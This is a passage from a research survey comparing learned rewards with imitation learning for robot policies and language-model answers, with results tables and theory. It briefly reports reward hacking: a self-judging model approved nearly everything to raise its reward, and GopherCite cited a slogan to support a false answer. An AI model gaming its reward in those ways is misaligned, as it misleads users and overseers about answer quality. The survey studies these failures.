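Giving the same data to another method can test whether extra data explain Recap's gain. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues trained policies with advantage-weighted regression, using the attempts collected for the final Recap policy and advantages from the same value network. This method reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were slower, and it struggled to improve on the starting policy's throughput.

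The robot's recorded practice and a value network to favor the better actions were therefore not enough. One likely reason is that weighting largely discards the poor attempts, while conditioning uses them to teach the policy what a negative label means. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also fell far short of Recap with the same data. It needed very small updates to stay stable because it was learning from attempts by older policies.

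Recap had a head start over advantage-weighted regression, which started from a model pre-trained without advantage labels. The comparison also lacked a policy that cloned the same attempts with equal weights, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the added data. T-shirt folding already succeeded almost every time, so any method could improve little besides speed.

Weighting can help a lot when the starting policy often fails. Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts by an imitation policy on each of four real tasks and scored them with their progress model. They duplicated the best attempts, cut good but incomplete ones shortly after their point of greatest progress, and discarded the rest. They then cloned what remained, with no online reinforcement learning. For comparison, they scored the same attempts with the original vision-language model.

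| Successes in 60 trials | Imitation baseline | Original model's scores | Progress model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The success rate for pulling out a tissue rose by 80 percentage points. If the collected attempts succeeded about as often as the baseline did in testing, only around five of the 60 worked, so copying a few successes was apparently enough. The original model's scores worked even better on this task, so the gain did not depend on specialized reward training. But the same scores made the drawer policy much worse, which shows that the choice of attempts matters. The gain on the can task was seven successes in 60, which could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues did not test cloning on all 60 attempts without weights, or on only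 those that a person marked as successful.

Robometer can also select demonstrations from a large, unlabeled collection. Liang and colleagues used it to find 100 short clips for each of two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer, and fine-tuned a policy on each set. The policies succeeded in 65% and 70% of 20 trials, while policies trained on clips chosen by other methods succeeded in at most 15%. The other methods also found mostly relevant clips, but more of those clips showed failed or clumsy attempts. Choosing better demonstrations can therefore improve a policy substantially without any new practice.

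### Accurate rewards and better policies

During practice, a progress model's most important task is to tell failures from successes. Researchers often measure these models by how steadily their scores rise during a successful video, which can miss this ability. A common measure of it is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a model ranks every pair of attempts correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses every pair.

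Liang and colleagues tested their reward models on robot videos from new scenes. A version trained only to predict progress had a correlation of 0.93 with time in successful videos, but a tau of only 0.31. Adding comparisons and failures to the training barely changed the correlation, at 0.94, but doubled the tau to 0.64. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.64 means about 82% of pairs were in the right order. The RoboReward models had tau values of 0.50 and 0.47.

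ReWiND showed a similar trade-off. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues gave the network the position of every frame, the rank correlation between its progress predictions and time on new demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the rank correlation between its predictions and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71, probably because the network could predict progress by counting frames. Removing the rewound videos lowered the second correlation further, to 0.56.

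A learned reward can also help when its absolute values are inaccurate. Wu and colleagues' progress model matched the exact label only 14% of the time and came within 0.2 of it about half the time. But on attempts by the imitation policy, it ordered pairs of states correctly 80% of the time, and training a policy depends mainly on identifying which outcomes are better. Their completion model was 69% accurate, about the same as the original vision-language model, and led to similar policy performance.

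Better ordering generally went with better policies, but the size of the improvement depended on the rest of the system. Robometer outperformed RoboReward in both groups' experiments, by 30 points on the real bowl task and by 4 points in Wu and colleagues' simulation. RoboReward helped the bowl policy considerably, but practice with it left the simulated policy slightly below its imitation baseline.

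### Do precise tasks gain more?

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, so its gain over imitation is the share of trials in which imitation failed. Many of the largest gains came on tasks that need precision or fast movement, such as fitting a timing belt or whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. But precision alone doesn't predict the gain. Pushing a flexible cable into a tight clip is delicate, yet imitation already succeeded 95% of the time. Imitation also scored the same on SSD assembly as on the simpler object handover, at 79%.

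Simple pick-and-place can gain just as much when the starting policy is poor. Robometer raised success at putting a bowl on a table by 65 points. With Wu and colleagues' weighted cloning, success rose by 18 and 12 points on the two pick-and-place tasks, 15 points on opening a drawer, and 80 points on pulling out a tissue. Recap mostly made T-shirt folding faster, but it made the espresso and varied laundry tasks both faster and much more reliable.

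The starting failure rate therefore seems to predict the gain better than the precision a task requires, though no study compared precise and simple tasks using equally good imitation policies. A policy that often fails can improve only if the robot sometimes succeeds or a person can show it how. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that ReWiND did not help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task. Without human corrections, HIL-SERL never learned to assemble the dashboard.

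## How much does a learned reward add in question answering?

People usually prefer answers from a language model trained on a learned reward to answers from one trained only by imitation. They did so 58% of the time in an early test on long explanations, and 73% of the time in a later test on a broad mix of requests. Accuracy improved less consistently, and scores on some reading tests fell. Early studies found that using a reward model to choose the best of 64 answers could help more than using it for reinforcement learning.

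### Three kinds of answer

| Kind of answer | Example question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Long explanation | Why do we treat certain words as "bad"? | Which of two answers people prefer, or how many claims have support |
| Short fact | Where did the ancestors of the domestic goat originate? | Match with a known answer |
| Multi-step reasoning | A competition mathematics problem | Whether the final answer is correct |

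Numbers from different rows are hard to compare because some measure preference and others measure accuracy. On a preference test 50% is a tie, so 58% is a modest lead, while an accuracy gain of 8 points means 8 more correct answers in every 100. A long answer can also win a preference test by being clearer or better organized, without being more accurate.

### One question, from demonstration to reinforcement learning

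Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit questions whose askers want simple explanations. The question about "bad" words is from its test set. Each training stage used its own questions, but a question like this one would go through the following steps:

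1. **Cloning.** A person searches the web, quotes useful passages and writes an answer. The model learns to predict each browser command from a written summary of the situation, and then to write the answer from the quoted passages. There were about 6,000 demonstrations.
2. **Preference collection.** Trained models produce two answers to the question, each with its own references. A person decides which is better or calls a tie. There were about 21,500 comparisons.
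3. **Reward model.** A copy of the cloned model, with a new final layer, learns from these comparisons. A tie counts as a 50% chance for each answer.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The cloned model browses and answers, and receives the reward model's score at the end, with the usual KL penalty at each token.

Answering explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, even though it takes far fewer steps. The model therefore wrote 15 more answers from the same references after each full attempt, which roughly halved the amount of practice it needed.

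Best-of-n uses the first three steps, then has the reward model choose among up to 64 of the cloned model's answers.

### Selection beat reinforcement learning

With the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the answers after reinforcement learning to the cloned model's answers 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the cloned model to a single one 68% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with this selection was little better than selection alone.

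These gains can be roughly converted into extra demonstrations. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 58% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.32, and a 68% preference to 0.75. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13. If that trend continued, cloning would need five to six times as many demonstrations to match reinforcement learning, or roughly 27,000 more, whereas the reward model had trained on about 16,000 comparisons. Matching best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings. These are extrapolations from a reward model's scores, but they suggest that collecting comparisons was an efficient way to improve the answers.

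The researchers suggest several reasons why selection did better than reinforcement learning. Selection uses much more computation per question, and it can try many websites before judging which were useful. The reward model had trained mostly on answers from cloned and best-of-n models, so it may have been less reliable on answers produced by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also takes more tuning.

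The imitation baseline also needed careful tuning. The researchers closed much of the gap they first saw between cloning and reinforcement learning by adjusting the number of training passes and the randomness of sampling. Without this tuning, they would have considerably overestimated the benefit of the learned reward.

People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A perfect copy of the demonstrators would win half the time, so the reward model probably added something that the demonstrations lacked. However, a model trained only by imitation could also win more than half the time if it made fewer random mistakes than the demonstrators.

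### Short and long answers from one system

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) measured short and long answers in the same way. Its system, GopherCite, reads pages from Google Search and returns an answer with a word-for-word quotation as evidence. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The table shows how often an answer passed both tests. The questions with short answers came from the Natural Questions dataset, and those with long answers came from ELI5.

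| Method | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with selection | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |

Reinforcement learning added about 10 points to a single answer on both short-answer and long-answer questions. Selection added about 30 points on short answers and 21.5 on long ones. Combining the two gave the best result on long answers but did worse than selection alone on short ones.

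The tests used only 115 short questions and 121 long ones. If we treat the ratings as independent, each 10-point gain is about the size of its margin of error at 90% confidence. However, the two gains are similar and in the same direction as the preference results from WebGPT.

Selection helped partly because it offered a choice of sources. The 64 answers drew on different web pages in turn, so the reward model could reject answers that relied on poor pages. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning reduced this benefit by making the answers less varied. The reinforcement learning training also used more long questions than short ones, which may explain why combining it with selection did worse on short answers.

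The SFT baseline was trained on answers that the original language model had written and raters had approved, not on answers written by people, so it had already benefited from human judgments. The gain from reinforcement learning comes on top of that. But the two methods still had unequal information. SFT was stopped after fewer than 8,000 approved answers to change the model as little as possible, while the reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs.

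The reward model was also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, more than 90% of its remaining short answers and more than 80% of its long ones passed both tests. The reward model's scores were a better guide to which answers to withhold than the SFT model's probabilities for its own answers.

A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that invite common misconceptions, 59% of the SFT model's best-of-16 answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were both true and informative. The original model, without any of this training, scored 21%. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Its reward had taught it to find support for an answer, which the slogan provides.

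### Preference and accuracy can move apart

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same stages to requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. People ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, which gives at least 200,000 comparisons. Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computation as SFT, but less than 2% of what the original GPT-3 had needed.

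People preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the SFT model 73.4% of the time. This is the strongest early result for reinforcement learning over imitation, but only about 15% of the requests were questions, and nearly half asked for new text, such as a story. The SFT model had also benefited slightly from the human comparisons, because the researchers used the reward model trained on them to choose which version of the SFT model to keep.

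The results of their accuracy tests are more complicated. The table gives scores for the largest models. The TruthfulQA prompt included six example questions with answers. The other three tests used prompts without examples and were scored by F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

| Test | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus general text |
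|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC, a series of questions about a passage | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| DROP, counting and comparing within a passage | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the TruthfulQA score, but only about half of the improvement came from an increase in true answers, from 51.5% to 75.5%. The other half came because the model stopped giving true but uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment", which had made up about a quarter of the SFT model's answers.

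These scores may be unreliable because another model assigned them automatically. Nakano and colleagues used human raters on this test because WebGPT's answers differed too much from those the automatic judge was trained to score. Ouyang and colleagues describe their models' improvement over GPT-3 in human evaluations as "small but significant", so the automatic scores may exaggerate the gain over SFT as well.

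On the three reading tests, reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT, by 14 points on SQuADv2 and about 11 on QuAC. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text recovered most of the loss. The resulting model, InstructGPT, scored about 2 points above SFT on SQuADv2 and nearly 4 points below it on QuAC. On SQuADv2 it was still below the original GPT-3, which scored 64.3. The learned reward therefore did not reliably make short answers about a given passage more accurate, although people clearly preferred the model's answers overall.

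When a task had to rely only on information in the prompt, InstructGPT added unsupported information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is the study's best-known result on invented facts, but it does not measure a gain over imitation either, because GPT-3 was trained on neither the demonstrations nor the comparisons.

Training on the reward can also produce a style that makes answers less useful. InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and its answer began with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they instructed raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

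### Exact checking is not a learned reward

A program can check many mathematics answers against a known solution, and it can test code by running it. Reinforcement learning with these checks as the reward has produced large gains in reasoning. Those gains are not evidence for learned rewards, because a fixed rule determines what counts as correct.

A language model that judges answers provides a learned reward even if nobody trained it on judgments of that task, because its scores come from patterns in its training data. It can also repeat the same kind of mistake. Recent studies often use such a judge instead of a reward model trained on new human comparisons. This saves labeling, but like the pretrained robot rewards, it gives the learner outside knowledge that an imitation baseline may lack.

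### Helpfulness and following instructions

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with a recent and demanding form of imitation. The starting model had about 7 billion parameters and had already been through SFT on mathematics and code. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each training request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A 20-billion-parameter judge then answered those questions for each response, and the reward was the share of items the response satisfied. For example, if a request asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that gives three bullet points about Paris but uses the word once satisfies two of the three items and gets a reward of two-thirds.

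The SFT baseline trained on answers from a 120-billion-parameter model, which is six times as large as the judge. The first row shows scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following with 541 requests whose requirements a program can check, such as length or keywords. The other rows show scores on mathematics tests, a subject none of the reinforcement learning runs trained on.

| Test | Starting model | SFT on a 120B model's answers | Reinforcement learning, 20B judge |
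|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.9% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| MATH500 | 87.6% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 31.8% | 39.3% |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation by 2.3 points on the task it trained for, a gap of about 12 requests in 541 that chance could explain. The imitation model had already gained 8 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning gained, so on instruction following the learned reward added little to a strong set of examples.

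Even this small lead depended on how the judge scored the responses. When the 20B judge gave one overall verdict instead of using a checklist, reinforcement learning reached 80.8%, slightly below SFT. With a 120B judge, reinforcement learning did about equally well either way, reaching 85.6% with the overall verdict and 85.0% with the checklist. A checklist seems to help most when the judge is weak, because errors on separate items can partly cancel out.

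The quality of the judge mattered more. After 200 training steps with the same checklists, the score was 82.4% with the 20B judge and 84.0% with the 120B judge. When the starting model was the judge, the score was 73.8%, no better than before training. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, as it does when the smaller model copies the larger one's answers.

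Dash and colleagues also let the model judge its own answers while it was still training. Its instruction-following score fell to 55.1% after 400 steps, because it could raise its reward by approving nearly everything. With several safeguards, including training on labeled examples of correct judgments, the score reached 77.0%, which is higher than the starting model's score but well below that of SFT on the stronger model's answers.

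Self-judgment worked better in Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), *Rubric Curriculum RL*. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so training could not make it more lenient. It compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, and the researchers added a new criterion at regular intervals to keep the policy from training too long against a fixed target. The trained model's win rate over its starting model was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion.

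Those win rates are for creative writing, against an instruction-tuned model with no further training. They show that the method improved the models, and that larger models improved more. They do not measure a gain over imitation, because no baseline was trained on examples of good stories.

The same study includes a question-answering test, HealthBench, which scores answers in health conversations against lists of criteria. The table shows the improvement over a starting model with 4 billion parameters. The last column covers a subset of the test whose criteria several medical professionals had approved.

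| Reward during training | Full test | Approved criteria |
|---|---|---|
| All general criteria from the start, one overall score | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Separate criteria for each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| General criteria added gradually, separate scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| General criteria added gradually, answers compared in pairs | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Adding the criteria gradually made a large difference, while comparing answers in pairs added only 1 to 2 points. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists every side effect of a suggested treatment, are fairly easy to judge one answer at a time. The training criteria came from the test's own scoring lists, so training rewarded what the test measures. SFT on good health answers might have produced a similar improvement, but the study has no such baseline.

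For helpfulness and style, the evidence that a learned reward beats imitation is strongest where people judged the answers directly, as they did for WebGPT and InstructGPT. In the one recent comparison with a strong teacher's answers, imitation could provide most of the gain.

### Factual correctness in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so researchers often split it into single claims and check each one. They can then measure precision, the share of the answer's claims that are correct, and coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. If there are ten relevant facts and an answer states four of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% but its coverage is 40%.

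*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two reward designs. The first rewards precision, the share of claims that are supported, with added terms for detail and relevance. Without those terms, it would favor very short answers. The second compares the answer with retrieved documents and gives no reward if it finds any inconsistency. An answer with nine supported claims and one false one would earn 0.9 for precision under the first design and nothing under the second. The second design gives the policy less guidance, but the policy cannot make up for a false claim by adding true ones.

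Retrieving documents for every claim is slow during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces retrieval with a checklist of facts prepared in advance, which measures coverage, and a reward model that estimates whether each claim is true. The reward model is fully learned, while rewards based on retrieved evidence are partly learned, since a model usually has to decide whether a document supports a claim.

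Training on such rewards can improve factual accuracy substantially. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), reinforcement learning on a factuality reward raised precision by an average of 23.1 points across six tests of long answers. The answers also contained 23% more factual statements, and a judge model rated them at least as helpful as before. With gains of this size, an answer with 12 correct claims out of 20 would instead have about 15 out of 18.

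This is better evidence than a preference test because the model did not become more accurate by saying less. But the 23.1-point improvement is over the base model, and the study also trained SFT models to reason about facts, so imitation alone may have produced some of it.

Nakano and colleagues point out that imitation's training objective rewards some false statements, such as a common misconception that appears often in the training text. More training text of the same kind would not remove the misconception. A reward based on checking claims can penalize it directly, provided that the sources don't repeat it and the judge doesn't believe it. If raters judge only whether a quotation supports a claim, a model can still succeed with a misleading quotation.

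A learned reward therefore plausibly improves factual correctness over imitation, possibly by a large amount for long answers, but this gain is less certain than the gain in preference. For short answers, GopherCite's 10-point gain measures support from a source rather than correctness, and the reading tests show that rewarding general helpfulness can reduce accuracy.

### Reasoning

In Dash and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning beats SFT by more in mathematics than in instruction following, with gaps of 6.0 points on MATH500 and 7.5 on AIME 2024. Much of the difference arises because SFT lowered scores. On MATH500, SFT lost 4 points and reinforcement learning gained 2. On AIME 2024, the loss from SFT and the gain from reinforcement learning each account for about half of the gap. That test has only 30 problems, so 7.5 points is little more than two problems.

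The comparison therefore shows mainly that reinforcement learning preserved an existing skill, while SFT on another model's answers damaged it. The researchers attribute the damage to SFT training the model to match a particular set of answers. They did not test SFT on the model's own best answers, which would also have kept the model closer to its starting point.

The same study trained a model using rewards from exact rule checks instead of a learned judge, so the two kinds of reward can be compared directly.

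| Test | Starting model | Exact rule checks | Learned judge, 20B | Learned judge, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.9% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| MATH500 | 87.6% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 40.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 28.5% |

Exact checks did better on instruction following, where the test uses the same kind of rules. The learned judges did slightly better on mathematics, possibly because the rules covered only features such as length and keywords, while the checklists could also cover whether the content was right. The differences are at most about 3 points, so this explanation has little support yet.

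For reasoning questions with a known answer, there is little reason to use a learned reward, since an exact check takes less compute and is harder to exploit. A learned reward is more useful when no program can check the answer, as with a written explanation of why a method works. None of these studies trained a model on such questions with a learned reward and compared it with SFT, so the size of the gain over SFT is unknown.

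## Does it matter whether answers are ranked or only right or wrong?

Summaries can be ranked from better to worse, while code either passes its tests or fails. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether this difference predicts when learning from preferences improves on imitation. Preference models were much better than imitation models at recognizing good answers on ranked tasks, but about equal on right-or-wrong tasks. But learned rewards have helped considerably with math problems, which also have right or wrong answers. Theoretical work suggests a different cause: imitation learns slowly when demonstrations vary in quality, which can happen even when every demonstration is correct.

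### Nine tasks and two losses

Askell and colleagues used seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the last. For each task they had pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and they fine-tuned the models in two ways. Imitation used the ordinary SFT loss on the good answer and ignored the bad one. Preference modeling gave each answer a score r and minimized

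log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

which is the Bradley-Terry loss written differently. They used it even for right-or-wrong tasks, although they note that predicting whether each answer is correct would be more natural there.

Each model then had to recognize the better answers. Preference models judged answers by their scores, and imitation models by the average log-probability per token. Without the averaging, an imitation model would tend to favor short answers, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability.

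| Kind of task | Dataset | What the model had to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Learn to Summarize | The summary that trained workers preferred |
| Ranked | HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of an event |
| Ranked | Utilitarianism | The more pleasant of two scenarios |
| Right or wrong | Code Correctness | Code that passes its tests |
| Right or wrong | Lambada | The missing last word of a passage |
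| Right or wrong | Commonsense morality | Whether an action is acceptable |
| Right or wrong | Deontology | Whether a claim about a duty is reasonable |
| Right or wrong | Justice | Whether a claim about fair treatment is reasonable |
| Right or wrong | Virtue | Whether a character shows a given trait |

Preference modeling did far better than imitation on all three ranked tasks, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On the six right-or-wrong tasks, the two methods performed similarly.

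The division between the two groups is somewhat loose. HellaSwag marks one answer as correct, but Askell and colleagues call it ranked because the other answers are only less sensible. They also point out that code that passes its tests can still be better or worse written.

Language models wrote all of HellaSwag's wrong answers. A preference model, unlike an imitation model, trains on the bad answers as well as the good ones, so it may learn to spot machine-written text. Many of the summaries were machine-written too. But the utilitarian scenarios contain no machine-written text and still showed a clear gap, so spotting such text can't be the whole explanation.

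### Half a million Python functions

The code experiment was the largest test of a right-or-wrong task:

1. The researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories. The available tests had to run at least half of each function's lines.
2. They deleted the code inside each function but kept its first line and description. Every code model with up to 13 billion parameters then wrote eight new versions.
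3. They ran the tests and paired versions that passed with versions that failed.
4. They trained imitation models on the passing versions and preference models on the pairs.
5. For each function in a separate test set, a model wrote 100 versions. An imitation model and a preference model of the same size ranked them, and the researchers measured how often the top-ranked version was correct.

Models wrote all the code in the pairs, so a preference model gained nothing from distinguishing human-written code from model-written code. The two rankings chose correct code about equally often. The versions that the preference models scored highest were also not reliably the best, which Askell and colleagues call a failure of robustness.

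### What imitation does with mediocre examples

Askell and colleagues' explanation for the ranked result is that an engineer using imitation must either train only on the best examples, which leaves less data, or train the model to copy many mediocre ones.

Suppose one pair contains summaries of quality 9 and 7, and another contains summaries of quality 5 and 3. Imitating the better summary in each pair raises the probability of both the 9 and the 5, although the 5 is worse than the discarded 7. Imitating only the 9 would halve the training data. A preference model can learn from all four summaries, because each pair shows what makes a summary better. When answers are only right or wrong, all the right answers are equally good, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between imitating weaker examples and training on fewer.

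Preference models also had more information, because they trained on the bad answers too. But they had the same advantage on the right-or-wrong tasks, where it made little difference, so bad answers seem to help most when the good ones vary in quality.

The study's main limit is that it measured how well models judge answers, not how well they produce them. Askell and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these scores. They reasoned that a model that can't recognize good outcomes will struggle to learn to reach them, so they expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the preference model's accuracy. This is plausible, but overoptimization could weaken the link. The code experiment comes closest to measuring a real gain, since picking the top version of 100 is a form of best-of-n.

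The researchers also trained preference models on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before fine-tuning them on a specific task, and this worked better when they first converted the rankings into separate labels of good and bad. The advantage was about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after 5,000. They suspect that a model trained on one detailed ranking has to unlearn part of it before it can learn another.

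### Verifiers for math problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) found a large benefit from a learned reward on a task where answers are only right or wrong. Its dataset, GSM8K, has 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems at grade-school level. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100 so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the answer is Jeff's share.

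The imitation baseline was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on written solutions. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a model more briefly, to keep its solutions varied, and sampled 100 solutions from it for each training problem. They labeled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer ($80 for Jeff's share), even if the reasoning was faulty. They trained a success model, called a verifier, on these labels and used it to pick the best of 100 solutions to each test problem.

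With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so adding the verifier improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Askell and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their imitation baseline was much stronger. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of math problems, but the code models had already trained on millions of Python files. A model trained on that much Python may already give correct code a higher probability than faulty code, which leaves less for a preference model to improve. The same may be true of Lambada, since language models are first trained to predict the next word.

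A shortage of fine-tuning data can't fully explain the conflict. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers helped only with larger training sets. The researchers think a verifier trained on few problems memorizes the right answers before it learns to recognize sound reasoning. If the baselines' strength explains the conflict, the important factor is probably how much related material the model saw before fine-tuning.

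The two studies also gave their baselines different numbers of attempts. Cobbe and colleagues compared a single answer from the baseline with one the verifier chose from 100, while Askell and colleagues had both methods rank the same 100 pieces of code. The math result therefore combines the benefit of extra attempts with the benefit of the verifier's ranking, and the code result reflects only the difference in ranking. Ranking the 100 math solutions by the fine-tuned model's own probabilities would have separated the two effects.

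Much of the conflict may come from this difference in design. The math study shows that right-or-wrong labels can train a very useful judge, and the code study shows that a strong imitation model can sometimes judge just as well. In robotics, HIL-SERL used a reward of only 1 or 0 and made large gains over imitation, so a learned reward doesn't need ranked labels to be useful.

### When correct solutions vary in quality

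*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why imitation can do poorly even if every demonstration is correct. In its setup, a model has a budget of H tokens for each problem. The reward is 0 for each token until the model reaches the solution, then 1 for each remaining token. With a budget of 1,000, a solution reached after 300 tokens gets a total reward of about 700, and one reached after 800 gets about 200. This reward partly ranks the answers to a right-or-wrong problem, because correct solutions reached sooner score higher.

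Setlur and colleagues compare imitation methods with verifier-based methods. An imitation method receives n correct solutions from an expert. A verifier-based method receives n solutions written by the starting model, each labeled with its reward. It trains a verifier on these solutions, then optimizes a policy against that verifier.

The bound for imitation depends on σ, which measures how much the expert's choices of token change the reward it can expect to earn from then on. Two wordings that lead to the solution equally fast add nothing to σ, but a choice between a direct method and a long detour does. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case results are:

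- for any method that uses only the expert's solutions, an error of at least σ/√n, which becomes H/√n if σ grows in proportion to H
- for the verifier-based method, an error of at most (1/c) · H/n

Suppose H is 1,000 and c is 1. Increasing the number of examples, n, from 1,000 to 4,000 halves the imitation error from 31.6 to 15.8 and cuts the verifier-based error to a quarter, from 1 to 0.25. If n grows along with H, the gap between the two methods grows as √H.

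The constant c is the probability that a solution from the starting model earns at least σ√κ more than that model's average reward. Here σ now measures how much the starting model's own rewards vary, and κ limits how far the expert may differ from that model. If the average reward is 400, σ is 200 and κ is 0.25, the solution has to earn at least 500. If the starting model produces no such solutions, training with the verifier can't move the policy toward better ones.

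When Setlur and colleagues checked this on competition math problems with κ = 0.5, about a quarter of the model's correct solutions were good enough. This makes c about a quarter of the model's accuracy, so the guarantee is weaker on hard problems. For problems that the model solves 20% of the time, c is about 0.05 and the limit on the verifier-based error is about 20 times higher than with c = 1.

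The imitation bound is also a worst case. For some experts and rewards, no imitation method can do better, but imitation doesn't always do this badly. The two methods also train on different information. An expert solution and a reward label count equally toward n, although one can be much harder to obtain than the other.

The theory fits the pattern Askell and colleagues found. If a task rewards only the right final answer and every demonstration is correct, all the expert's choices lead to the same reward. Then σ is zero, and the bound gives no reason to expect imitation to learn slowly. On a ranked task, demonstrations usually differ in quality, so σ is positive. This also agrees with Foster and colleagues' finding that cloning generally learns more slowly from a random demonstrator than from a deterministic one.

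Setlur and colleagues tested the theory in two settings:

In a toy task, GPT-2 XL had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens that depended on the question. The researchers trained one model by imitation (SFT) on correct solutions sampled from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, they trained a reward model and then ran REINFORCE with a KL penalty. As the token budget grew, SFT fell further behind the expert, while reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until the reward model became less accurate at large budgets. When the researchers made the starting model's solutions less varied, SFT did better than reinforcement learning.

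For competition mathematics, the verifier chose among several solutions from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, because reinforcement learning with large token budgets needed too much compute. With 16,384 training examples, this selection used tokens about eight times as efficiently as SFT. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it used training data about six times as efficiently. Each SFT example consisted of a random number of wrong solutions followed by a correct one, so the model learned to produce wrong solutions first. Training on short correct solutions might have narrowed the gap.

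The researchers also sorted the math problems by how much their solutions varied. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, SFT did better than selection on problems whose solutions varied little, and worse on those whose solutions varied a lot. This is the best evidence that variation matters, because the result reversed within a single dataset, as the theory predicts. Selection did better on average because most problems were in the more varied group.

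Robots face a related difficulty when objects look the same but work differently. A closed door may need a push or a pull, so the demonstrations contain both actions for the same image. In *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot had to open doors, drawers and similar objects, and could use the results of its earlier attempts. A policy that used this history failed 20% of the time. With a verifier that used the same history to choose among proposed actions, the failure rate was 2%. The verifier had also trained on scored examples of bad actions, and it only selected actions, so the gain came from extra labels and selection rather than from reinforcement learning.

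### Learning from one of many correct answers

A math question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, but a student needs to write only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn from examples that each show a single correct answer, without any reward labels.

The usual guarantee for SFT assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited class, so that the learner can match how often the demonstrator gives each answer. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule for marking answers belongs to a limited class. They prove that this is a weaker assumption when the demonstrator is always correct. For example, a teacher can often say what makes a proof correct without being able to predict which proof a student will write.

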